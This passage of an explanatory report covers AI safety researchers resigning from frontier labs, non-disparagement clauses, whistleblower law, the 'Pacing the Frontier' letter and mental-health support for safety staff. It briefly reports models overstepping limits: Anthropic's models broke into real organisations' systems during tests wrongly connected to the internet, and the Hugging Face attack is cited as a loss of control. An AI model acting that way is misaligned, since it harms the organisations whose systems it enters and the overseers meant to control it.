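All three colleagues work on safety, so their support is weak evidence of what Anthropic's other staff think. Coxon told TIME that he had discussed his decision with many colleagues before leaving and that most agreed the industry was taking serious risks. He thought they stayed out of a kind of fatalism, having accepted that the race would happen and concluded that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Hubinger's and Marks's posts do not sound fatalistic, though, since both used their positions to draw attention to the problem.

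Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment. An Anthropic spokesperson later said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's benefits and risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. Anthropic thus defended its safety work, which Coxon had described as sincere, but did not answer his argument that no company can build such systems responsibly on its own.

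Amodei came closer to answering that argument in his essay, which called on the industry to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with it. The day before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki had written that he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). By the time of the BBC interview, Coxon and the heads of the companies he had criticised agreed that AI was moving too fast, but disagreed about whether to keep working on it in the meantime.

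### What the statements contain and leave out

| Person | Main objection | Most specific fact or decision mentioned | What the person asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Progress towards machines smarter than people | None about Google | No larger systems until companies know they can control them |
| Leike | OpenAI putting products before safety | His team's shortage of computing power | More work on preparing for the next models |
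| Kokotajlo | Leaders he did not trust with AGI | The Bing test in India | Freedom for staff to warn the public |
| Adler | The race between labs | None | Openness from labs about the regulation they need |
| Sharma | Pressure to set values aside | None | Nothing |
| Hitzig | Advertising in ChatGPT | The start of the advertising tests | Other sources of money, or independent control over users' data |
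| Coxon | The race to self-improving AI | The attack on Hugging Face, which was already public | Agreements to slow down, and perhaps a temporary ban on more capable models |

Leike, Kokotajlo and Hitzig complained about things OpenAI could have changed by itself, for example by giving Leike's team more computing power or dropping the advertisements. Adler and Coxon complained about competition between companies, which no single company can end. This may be partly why their statements contain fewer details about events inside the labs.

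Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no emails, no examples of leaders ignoring a warning and no proposals for legislation. She thought a vague warning was more likely to make people anxious than to change anything. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because everything he had revealed was already public.

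That description is accurate, but it is a criticism only if Coxon had misconduct to reveal. His remarks to Mills suggest that he had none, at least at Anthropic. He was objecting to a strategy that Anthropic defends openly, and an internal email about it might have added little. Forlini also saw an advantage in the lack of detail, because other researchers may find it easier to speak out if nobody expects them to provide proof.

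More detail does not seem to bring more attention. Lichtenberg found that Leike's complaint about OpenAI's priorities drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's much vaguer letter drew roughly a million in its first two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes this largely to timing, since by September a large majority of Americans opposed new data centres near their homes and were ready to hear bad news about AI. These figures count views, and one person can view a post many times.

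The seven researchers said little about their own mental health in their statements. Adler came closest, calling himself terrified. Leike wrote that stepping away was among the hardest things he had ever done. Coxon told TIME that he "definitely" regretted his work on AI, and that it takes time to absorb emotionally that there is "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong". None of the seven gave burnout or illness as a reason for leaving. This is weak evidence that they were well, because few people mention their health when they resign, and mentioning it while warning of catastrophe would give critics an easy reason to dismiss the warning. People who leave because they are exhausted may also be more likely to do so without a public statement.

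### Confidentiality, equity and non-disparagement

Employees of AI companies normally sign confidentiality agreements that still apply after they leave. They can share an opinion, such as Coxon's view that neither company is acting responsibly, without revealing a secret, but posting the emails and screenshots that Forlini wanted probably would reveal one and could lead to a lawsuit. The public therefore mostly hears former employees' conclusions without the internal evidence behind them.

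A non-disparagement clause restricts opinions as well, so someone who has signed one may be unable to criticise a former employer even on the basis of a newspaper article. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign such a clause with no end date and to promise not to reveal that it existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which for many was most of what they had earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the sales in which staff turned their equity into cash.

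Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put at risk equity worth about $1.7 million, or roughly 85% of his family's net worth. He had already earned that money, whereas Coxon gave up future earnings. Few people could afford to refuse, and those who signed could not disclose that they had. Most former employees did not criticise OpenAI, and outsiders could not tell whether they were satisfied or bound by a contract.

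OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the Vox report. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. OpenAI also released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

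Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the clauses were concealed and that the company dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder said in 2024 that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed. The post disputes this, citing former employees who say the wording was explicit. The co-founder also said that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

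Former employees still face financial pressure now that these clauses have ended. Those who hold shares in a private AI company could lose money if their warnings lower its value, and many will want another job in a small industry.

### Whistleblower law

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk. They wanted companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent this, and to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. If that process failed, they wanted to be able to go public without retaliation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

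California partly closed this gap with Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Developers also cannot use a contract to prevent such a report. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model has escaped its developer's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to prove it.

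The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on how the company is responding. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if they win, recover legal costs.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to reports made to the press or the public.

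SB 53 would probably not have protected Coxon's thread, since he worked on pretraining and posted on X. His objection to the race might also have been too general. Hitzig's complaint about advertising had nothing to do with catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Hubinger and Marks probably have jobs that the law covers, but it would not protect their posts on X, so they relied on Anthropic's willingness to let them speak.

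Federal trade secret law similarly gives employees immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This immunity does not cover publishing the secret.

European law gives more protection to people who go public. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can protect someone who tells the press or posts online if official reports have brought no suitable response, or if the person has good reason to think the public faces an imminent danger. The person must also reasonably believe they are revealing a breach of the law, so a researcher who only thought the race was reckless would not qualify.

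## What a safety resignation tells others

Outsiders can rarely check what happens inside a frontier lab, so they look for clues in what its former employees do. When a researcher resigns and warns the public, some people consider the researcher a credible witness, while others suspect exhaustion, ambition or marketing. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same resignation, and each fits some known cases better than others.

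### Competing explanations

In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) treats Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 as an insider's warning, and argues that it became "a disclosure" once Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger publicly endorsed it. Hubinger confirmed something outsiders could only have guessed, that people at the company sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. But neither man revealed a hidden decision or an unpublished test result. Daniel Kokotajlo's story about Microsoft testing Bing in India was closer to ordinary whistleblowing, because it contained a new fact that Microsoft later confirmed. Forlini reported that the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected "terrible policy" to follow.

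Other departures look more like protests against one employer. Jan Leike left OpenAI and soon took a similar job at Anthropic, so he evidently thought another company could do better. Coxon, by contrast, told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and was not currently cutting corners on safety (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). His resignation is therefore not evidence that Anthropic is worse than its competitors.

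Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic hoping to study poetry, which could suggest burnout. His letter mentioned neither burnout nor a new job, as NE Herald noted, though people often leave such things out. Leike quickly returned to the same kind of work, which makes burnout less likely in his case. Coxon left the industry after four months in a new post, which could suggest exhaustion, but he then gave a string of interviews, which an exhausted person would probably avoid. Even if one of them was burnt out, his warning could still be right.

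A resignation can also help a career, since it may bring fame and offers from advocacy groups. Sceptics pointed out that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo considers this a normal press embargo. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, also saw "opportunistic media coordination" but no conspiracy, and thought nobody involved had expected the post to spread so far. The planning shows that Coxon wanted attention, but so would someone who sincerely thought everyone was in danger. His later choices will be better evidence of his sincerity, and taking a well-paid job at another lab would count against it.

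Some readers suspect that these warnings are publicity for the AI companies. In the comments on an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport, several argued that labs encourage such fears to make their technology look revolutionary, or to bring in rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", as Calcalist reported, but someone doing marketing would also deny it. The content of his and Hubinger's statements is more persuasive evidence that the companies didn't arrange the warnings, though they may still benefit from them. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would hurt sales. Hubinger announced that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, reportedly about a month before the company was due to sell shares to the public.

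Lambert and Newport think the people issuing these warnings are sincere but wrong. Lambert believes Coxon meant well and that a substantial group of lab employees agree with Coxon. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. He says lab staff, especially at Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. Many of them bet early on today's methods and have repeatedly been right, but that doesn't guarantee their next forecast will be. Lambert expects AI to speed up AI research less than they expect, because people and organisations will remain bottlenecks and models are still weak at some kinds of reasoning. One reader replied that the attack on Hugging Face had already shown a serious loss of control without any AI self-improvement.

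In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He guesses that the companies pursue them because of a Silicon Valley belief in salvation through technology. Yet he calls the companies reckless for giving long-running, barely supervised agents powerful hacking tools, and urges them to stop. He rejects Coxon's forecast but shares much of Coxon's complaint about the companies' conduct.

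### What giving up money shows

Economists call an action a costly signal if it is too expensive for someone who doesn't mean it. Suppose that resigning with a warning brings fame worth F to anyone, and that a sincere person also values a clear conscience at C. Both must give up shares worth E. The insincere person resigns only if F is greater than E, and the sincere person if F + C is greater than E. When

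F < E < F + C

only the sincere person resigns. For example, if fame is worth $300,000, a clear conscience $1 million and the shares $800,000, the insincere person would lose $500,000 by resigning and the sincere person would gain as much.

Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic equity. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills, who noted that earlier safety resigners had worked for years and had presumably kept their shares. The signal is incomplete because Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell whether E was larger than F without knowing how much the Anthropic shares were worth. Kokotajlo's sacrifice is easier to judge because he said how much of his family's wealth was at stake.

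Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years may not mind losing money that would arrive later. The sacrifice is then smaller, but only for people who hold that belief, so resigning is still evidence of sincerity.

None of this makes the belief accurate. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops unharvested because they sincerely but wrongly believed the world would end that October. Coxon had far better reasons for his view, having spent three years training frontier models, but giving up his shares did not make those reasons any better. His expertise was also in making models capable rather than in controlling them.

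### How far to update

A worked example shows how much a resignation might reasonably change someone's mind. All the inputs are invented. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab with thousands of employees is reckless. She believes that at least one employee will resign with a public warning in a given year with a probability of 90% if the lab is reckless and 50% if it is careful. After one such resignation, the chance that the lab is reckless is

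(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 ÷ 0.58, or about 31%

Senior staff who remain at the lab then say publicly that they agree. If she thinks this is three times as likely at a reckless lab as at one that isn't, her odds that the lab is reckless rise from 0.45 to 1.35, a probability of about 57%.

The resignation alone has a modest effect on her estimate because the lab is so large. If a careful lab of 5,000 people has a 50% chance of at least one resignation with a warning, each employee has about a 1 in 7,200 chance of resigning that way. At a reckless lab of the same size, with a 90% chance of at least one, each employee's chance is about 1 in 2,200, more than three times as high. But with 5,000 people, somebody may well resign with a warning even at a careful lab. If the same individual chances applied at a lab of 50 people, one such resignation would raise her estimate from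 20% to about 45%.

On the original numbers, a year with no warnings would be stronger evidence than a year with one, since it would lower her estimate to about 5%. This inference holds only if employees are free to speak. OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who asked for whistleblower protection in 2024 said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A reckless lab might have more to hide and impose stricter agreements. If these cut the chance of a warning at a reckless lab from 90% to 40%, hearing one should make her slightly less suspicious of the lab.

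Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so some of its employees might issue public warnings even if the company were careful. Contented employees rarely announce that they are staying. If thousands of staff honestly estimate the danger, some too high and some too low, the ones who resign in alarm will mostly be those with the highest estimates.

Agreement from senior colleagues is the most doubtful evidence. Hubinger agreed that AI might kill everyone but said Anthropic was trying its best, which supports Coxon's account of the danger more than his charge that the company is irresponsible. A careful lab might also be more willing to let senior staff say such things, and colleagues who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to post.

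| Inputs | After the resignation | After senior staff agree |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 57% |
| A careful lab full of worried people has an 80% chance of a warning | 22% | 46% |
| Contracts cut the chance of a warning at a reckless lab to 40% | 17% | 38% |
| Senior staff are equally likely to agree at either kind of lab | 31% | 31% |
| Senior staff are half as likely to agree at a reckless lab | 31% | 18% |

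The same events could make her more or less suspicious of the lab, depending on which plausible inputs she uses. Even the 57% is the chance that the lab is reckless, not the chance that AI kills everyone.

Safety ratings and incident reports give outsiders more direct evidence of how a lab manages risk than one employee's decision to leave does. Gonzales reports that the Future of Life Institute's index of company safety practices for summer 2026 gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C overall, and both a D+ for existential safety. The day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. One had happened in January, but the company found it only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.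 The assessment is mixed evidence about the company's risk management, because the search was thorough but the discovery was late.

### Leaving or speaking from inside

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and trying to change it by complaining, arguing or organising. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

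Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, and resigned six weeks later. Hubinger signed the same letter and stayed. Stanciuc attributes the difference to one argument, that a less careful competitor would take over if Anthropic stopped. Hubinger decided this was a good enough reason to work there, but Coxon no longer thought so.

People who leave no longer depend on their employer's goodwill, but they lose access to its latest models and internal discussions, and the field moves so quickly that their knowledge may be out of date within months. Those who stay know more and can influence decisions, but outsiders may suspect them of holding back to protect their jobs or shares. Hubinger's post is more convincing than most statements by current staff because it was awkward for the company that pays him.

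Hirschman also pointed out that leaving an organization doesn't protect people from all the harm it does. A customer who switches car brands no longer suffers from the old one's faults, but a researcher who leaves a lab is still in danger from any catastrophe it causes. Leaving quietly therefore does little to protect a researcher who fears extinction, unless the lab struggles to replace them. This may be why several researchers made their resignations as public as they could.

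Employees' objections can carry more weight if enough of them threaten to leave. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned, and Altman was chief executive again within days. Researchers who want a slowdown have never made a threat on that scale.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The July letter was the largest recent example of speaking out. Its signatories wanted the US government to help create ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder pointed out, and they disagreed about whether one was needed.

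News reports put the number of the letter's signatories at between just over 1,100 and more than 1,300 because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 on 28 July, the day the letter came out. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. Some later articles repeated the early figure. Lichtenberg still wrote "more than 1,100" on 10 September, a day after Nolan wrote "more than 1,300" for the same magazine.

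Even the higher number is a small share of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a calculation based on LinkedIn headcounts from the day of publication. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. Employees who didn't sign may still have agreed with the letter, since many may not have seen it yet and others avoid petitions.

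Most people risked little by signing the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous, which suggests that they saw some risk in being named or valued their privacy.

The comments they left varied widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, as Coxon once did, was "quite afraid" of any path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, said it was "insane and suicidal" to build smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

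Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought the letter was too soft. He considered its opening line, that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed", a mild way to describe a dispute over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and let many more people sign.

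### What followed Coxon's post

Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of the post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

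Much of this was under way before Coxon resigned. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Altman paused some of its training and said AI development might need pacing, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together on a slower pace, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development. Amodei's essay came out four days after Coxon's post and already had the support of the heads of other companies, so he had probably begun preparing it before then. Coxon may have drawn more attention to these efforts, but the order of events can't show whether any of them would have gone differently without him.

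Amodei and Coxon also wanted different things. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon thought a temporary ban on more capable models might be necessary. In a piece published on the day of the CNN interview, paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That judgement was hasty, but there was some reason for doubt, because OpenAI had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August, a month after endorsing the July letter.

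The size of the audience doesn't show whether Coxon was right, because social cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on availability cascades, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. In a related process, an information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgement and copy what others appear to believe.

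Mowshowitz described the response as a preference cascade, in which people reveal opinions they already held once others reveal theirs. If he is right, the colleagues' posts are more informative, because they show what staff already believed. Hubinger's signature on the July letter fits that explanation, though the letter didn't mention extinction.

### The colleagues left behind

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Coxon urged other researchers to rethink their work. There is little public evidence of how they reacted. Some may have felt guilty for staying, and others relieved that someone had said in public what they said in private. A departure can also damage morale by taking away a friend or leaving more work for everyone else.

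Some staff were uneasy before he left. In a comment on the July letter, Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams had to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. Another Google engineer, Jon Wolverton, thought a way to slow down in an emergency would "help us all sleep a bit better at night". Interpreting any later survey that found guilt or exhaustion at the labs would require separating the effect of the resignation from this earlier unease.

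Hirschman warned that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives an organisation of its best critics. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees are especially cautious, and 20% of them leave each year compared with 10% of the rest. The lab replaces everyone who leaves, and one in five new hires is cautious. The cautious share falls from 20% to about 14% after five years and eventually settles near 11%. If well-known resignations also discouraged cautious people from applying, the share would fall further.

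The numbers are invented, and a resignation could have the opposite effect if it persuades cautious staff to organise or makes managers work harder to keep them. Ben Todd's impression that nearly everyone especially concerned about safety had left OpenAI suggests the loss can be large, but he is only one outsider. Labs could check by comparing resignation rates in safety teams with those elsewhere in the company, and by comparing staff surveys from before and after September 2026.

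## What has been tried to help, and how well it works

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of a treatment for distress about AI. People who want help have to rely on research into other fears, before-and-after results from one group course for effective altruists, and advice from colleagues who have felt the same way.

### What people do for themselves

Greenberg's team asked its respondents what had helped them most. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that therapy, medication and talking to friends and family came out best among people who had tried them. He gave no percentages, and people who recover may credit whatever they were doing at the time. Many respondents said they would advise newcomers to work at a sustainable pace, keep friends outside the field, and act on early signs of burnout, such as poor sleep.

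Greenberg advises people who fear extinction to accept the danger while working to reduce it. He compares them to a patient who will probably die within a year but can slightly improve the odds. A patient in denial might not seek treatment, and the frightening thought would keep coming back anyway. Rodriguez deals with hopelessness by focusing on the possible futures in which people's efforts make a difference, since she can't help in the others.

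*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects similar advice from LessWrong and elsewhere. In one of the essays it lists, Duncan Sabien suggests that people should judge themselves by whether they did their best, because nobody can control the outcome alone. This advice could backfire for people whose guilt comes from never feeling they have done their best.

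Some of Greenberg's respondents said their dread eased once they began working on the problem. This resembles behavioural activation, in which depressed people plan activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one, and record how much they did. They usually enjoy them more than they predicted. Trials support this treatment for depression, but the activities are things like seeing friends, not working on the source of the dread. Concrete work may help someone who is frightened and has nothing to do about it, but it is poor advice for a researcher who already can't stop working.

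Greenberg limits his news intake by subscribing to a service that sends him one story a day. AI researchers need to know more than that, so he suggests they choose a few reliable sources and ignore the rest. People find it easier to stop checking when they trust they won't miss anything important.

Taking a break from social media may improve wellbeing only slightly. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users' wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news.

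Many people scroll because they want to rest. Greenberg recommends that they instead do something equally restful that they will be glad they did, such as walking the dog or phoning a friend. Replacing scrolling with work doesn't help, because they will still need rest.

He also recommends motives other than guilt. He calls these "clean fuel", a term he takes from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. People who rely on guilt are often afraid to give it up, so he suggests experimenting on small tasks first, for example by working with a friend or choosing the part of a subject that seems most interesting. The experiment takes little effort, but he cites no trial of it.

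### Therapy when the fear may be reasonable

There is good evidence that therapy works in general. The therapist Hannah Boettcher told 80,000 Hours that people who receive it end up about 0.8 standard deviations better off than people who receive no treatment. Researchers write this as d = 0.8. Boettcher also said that therapy explains about 14% of the variation in outcomes, which is the same result in another form. For two groups of equal size,

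d² ÷ (d² + 4) = 0.64 ÷ 4.64, or about 14%

The type of therapy matters less than many people think. Clients do better when they trust their therapist, feel understood and expect the treatment to help. A therapist who knows something about AI may therefore have an advantage, because the client doesn't have to spend the first few sessions defending the idea that the danger is real.

Therapists who treat distress about climate change, like those who treat fear of AI, can't expect clients to feel better just by re-examining the evidence. Lindhe, Berg and colleagues (2024) describe an eight-week Swedish course called ClimateCope in *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress*. The course material deliberately did not question how serious climate change is. It treated participants' feelings as understandable, taught them ways to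 cope, and encouraged them to act on their values. Psychology students supervised by licensed psychologists sent participants weekly feedback. A case study, *From eco-anxiety to eco-paralysis*, similarly advises clinicians to present such anxiety as a rational response and to strengthen clients' belief that they can do something useful.

Exposure therapy, in which people gradually face what they fear, needs more adaptation. Greenberg used it to overcome social anxiety. He began by asking strangers the time and eventually asked men he didn't know for a hug. He expected someone to punch him, but nobody reacted badly.

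A researcher who compulsively checks X can test her belief this way that she will miss something vital if she doesn't look until morning. Nobody can disprove a fear of extinction this way. But therapists who treat chronic worry also ask clients to write out the scenario they fear and reread it until it becomes less overwhelming, which can work even if the scenario is plausible. Greenberg advises almost everyone to start small, because people who begin with the most frightening exercise may run away and become more afraid.

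### Trials in comparable settings

A review, *Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change*, found that only seven of 16 studies of treatments for climate distress reported how effective the treatment was. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* tested art and philosophy sessions for schoolchildren with eco-anxiety. Trials on other real dangers and workplace depression help fill the gap. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic* tested a tailored online course in the summer of 2020. National Elf Service's *MoodGym no better than informational websites according to new workplace RCT* describes a trial of an online course for depressed employees of BT, Transport for London and the National Health Service.

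| Treatment | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateCope | 60 adults | Waiting list | Less depression (d = 0.87), stress (0.76) and climate distress (0.79) |
| COVID-19 course | 52 people | Waiting list | Moderate to large improvements |
| Art and philosophy | Schoolchildren | Control group | No detectable effect; eco-anxiety fell anyway |
| MoodGYM | 637 employees | Websites with mental health information | No better |

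The two successful courses look better partly because the researchers compared them with waiting lists. People on a waiting list may put off looking for other help, which makes the treatment seem more effective. In the MoodGYM trial, depression scores improved as much in the group given ordinary websites as in the group that took the course. Without that comparison, the researchers might have credited the course with the improvement.

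ClimateCope is the closest of these to therapy for fear of AI, because the threat is real and has no end date. But most people distressed about climate change can avoid the subject for a day, whereas an AI safety researcher has to deal with it at work. The trial also found no significant effect on general anxiety or insomnia. With 30 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations and less chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit.

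### Rethink Wellbeing's group courses

The best-studied programme for effective altruists is the CBT Lab, which teaches cognitive behavioural therapy in small online groups. In the winter 2026–27 course (Rethink Wellbeing, 2026), groups meet for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks and again in week 12. A trained volunteer leads each group, and a clinical psychologist supervises the programme. The course takes four to five hours a week, including reading and practice. It is free, but most participants pay a $200 deposit, which they get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys.

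The organisation's operations lead has said the course may add four to eight productive hours to a participant's week. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab Amplifies Effective Altruists’ Impact* explains the higher figure. In 2024, participants reported working 2.7 more hours a week on average. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which Rethink Wellbeing counted as another 5.2 hours, making 7.9 in total.

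About a third of the gain comes from working longer hours, a doubtful benefit for people who already struggle to stop thinking about work. The rest is based on how productive participants thought they were.

Dropout could also inflate the result. Of the 59 people who started, eight dropped out and three didn't complete the survey in week 12, leaving 48. If those 11 people gained nothing, the average gain falls from 7.9 to 6.4 hours. Rethink Wellbeing assumes in its estimate of the financial benefit that the gain lasts a year, but the surveys covered only 16 weeks.

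*Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 218 people who took the standard course between 2023 and 2025. By week 12, their productivity had improved by 0.37 to 0.52 standard deviations, depending on the year. Average depression scores fell by about 2 to 2.5 points on a 24-point scale. Anxiety scores also fell in each year's group, but the change was statistically significant only in 2025. Results this similar across three years are unlikely to be due to chance.

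These results still don't show that the course caused the improvement, because the study had no untreated group. People often sign up for help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better three months later without the course.

In 2023 Rethink Wellbeing planned a randomised trial for the following year, but participants in the 2024 study chose their own course. The options were the standard course, a version with less guidance, and one based on Internal Family Systems, a therapy in which people explore conflicting parts of themselves. Rethink Wellbeing calls the study a "controlled clinical trial" but acknowledges that it had no untreated control group and cannot establish cause.

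Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference in results between the three formats, although people in the version with less guidance attended only 51% of sessions, compared with 81% in the standard course. Less guidance may work nearly as well, or much of the improvement may have had little to do with the course. The study could also have missed a real difference because, judging by its statistics, the comparison of depression scores included only about 95 of the 137 participants.

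There is fairly good evidence that people who finish the CBT Lab feel better than when they started, but only weak evidence that the course is the reason. The evidence for the claimed four to eight extra hours is even weaker. It is also unclear how well the results apply to AI safety workers, for whom there are no separate figures. Rethink Wellbeing's *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of a Guided Online Self-Help Program* (2024) excluded anyone in acute crisis, so it provides little evidence about the people in most danger. Rethink Wellbeing could get much better evidence of the course's effect by randomly choosing which applicants start immediately and which start three months later.

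### Why coaches have room for more clients

A coach with nearly five years of professional experience replied to the forum post that presented Greenberg's survey as evidence about AI safety. Apart from contacts made at conferences, the coach had received about a dozen enquiries from effective altruists and taken on fewer than half of them. A directory for the community lists 80 providers. The coach concluded that plenty of people needed help and there was enough capacity to provide it, but they weren't asking for it.

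Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead blamed poor outreach, since many people who could benefit don't read the forums and Slack channels where it advertises. The post's author hadn't found the existing directories very helpful when looking for a therapist, and wanted a vetted list of clinicians with experience of AI safety clients. Rethink Wellbeing's *We Gave EAs ~6 Extra Impactful Hours per Week* reports that many effective altruists dislike the idea of self-care.

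Cost probably matters too. Rethink Wellbeing says coaching or therapy typically costs $100 to $200 an hour. About 150 people joined its own courses in 2024, around half of them at low or no cost. Staff at frontier labs and AISI may also hesitate to see a therapist if they can't discuss the unreleased models that frighten them.

The spare capacity may be smaller than it looks. If half of the roughly 1,100 staff at AI safety organisations asked for help, the 80 providers would each need to take on about seven new clients. Coaches also can't replace a clinician for someone with severe depression.

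### Employers, colleagues and community norms

Employers can pay for help or change the work. 80,000 Hours has paid for its staff to take the CBT Lab, according to Rethink Wellbeing's *Applications Open*. Managers can also limit hours, insist that people take leave, and give them time off after a deadline. In July 2025 OpenAI largely shut down for a week so that staff could recover from working very long hours. OpenAI warned them in an internal memo that Meta would use the week to try to recruit them. A week off may help exhausted people, but it doesn't change their schedule afterwards.

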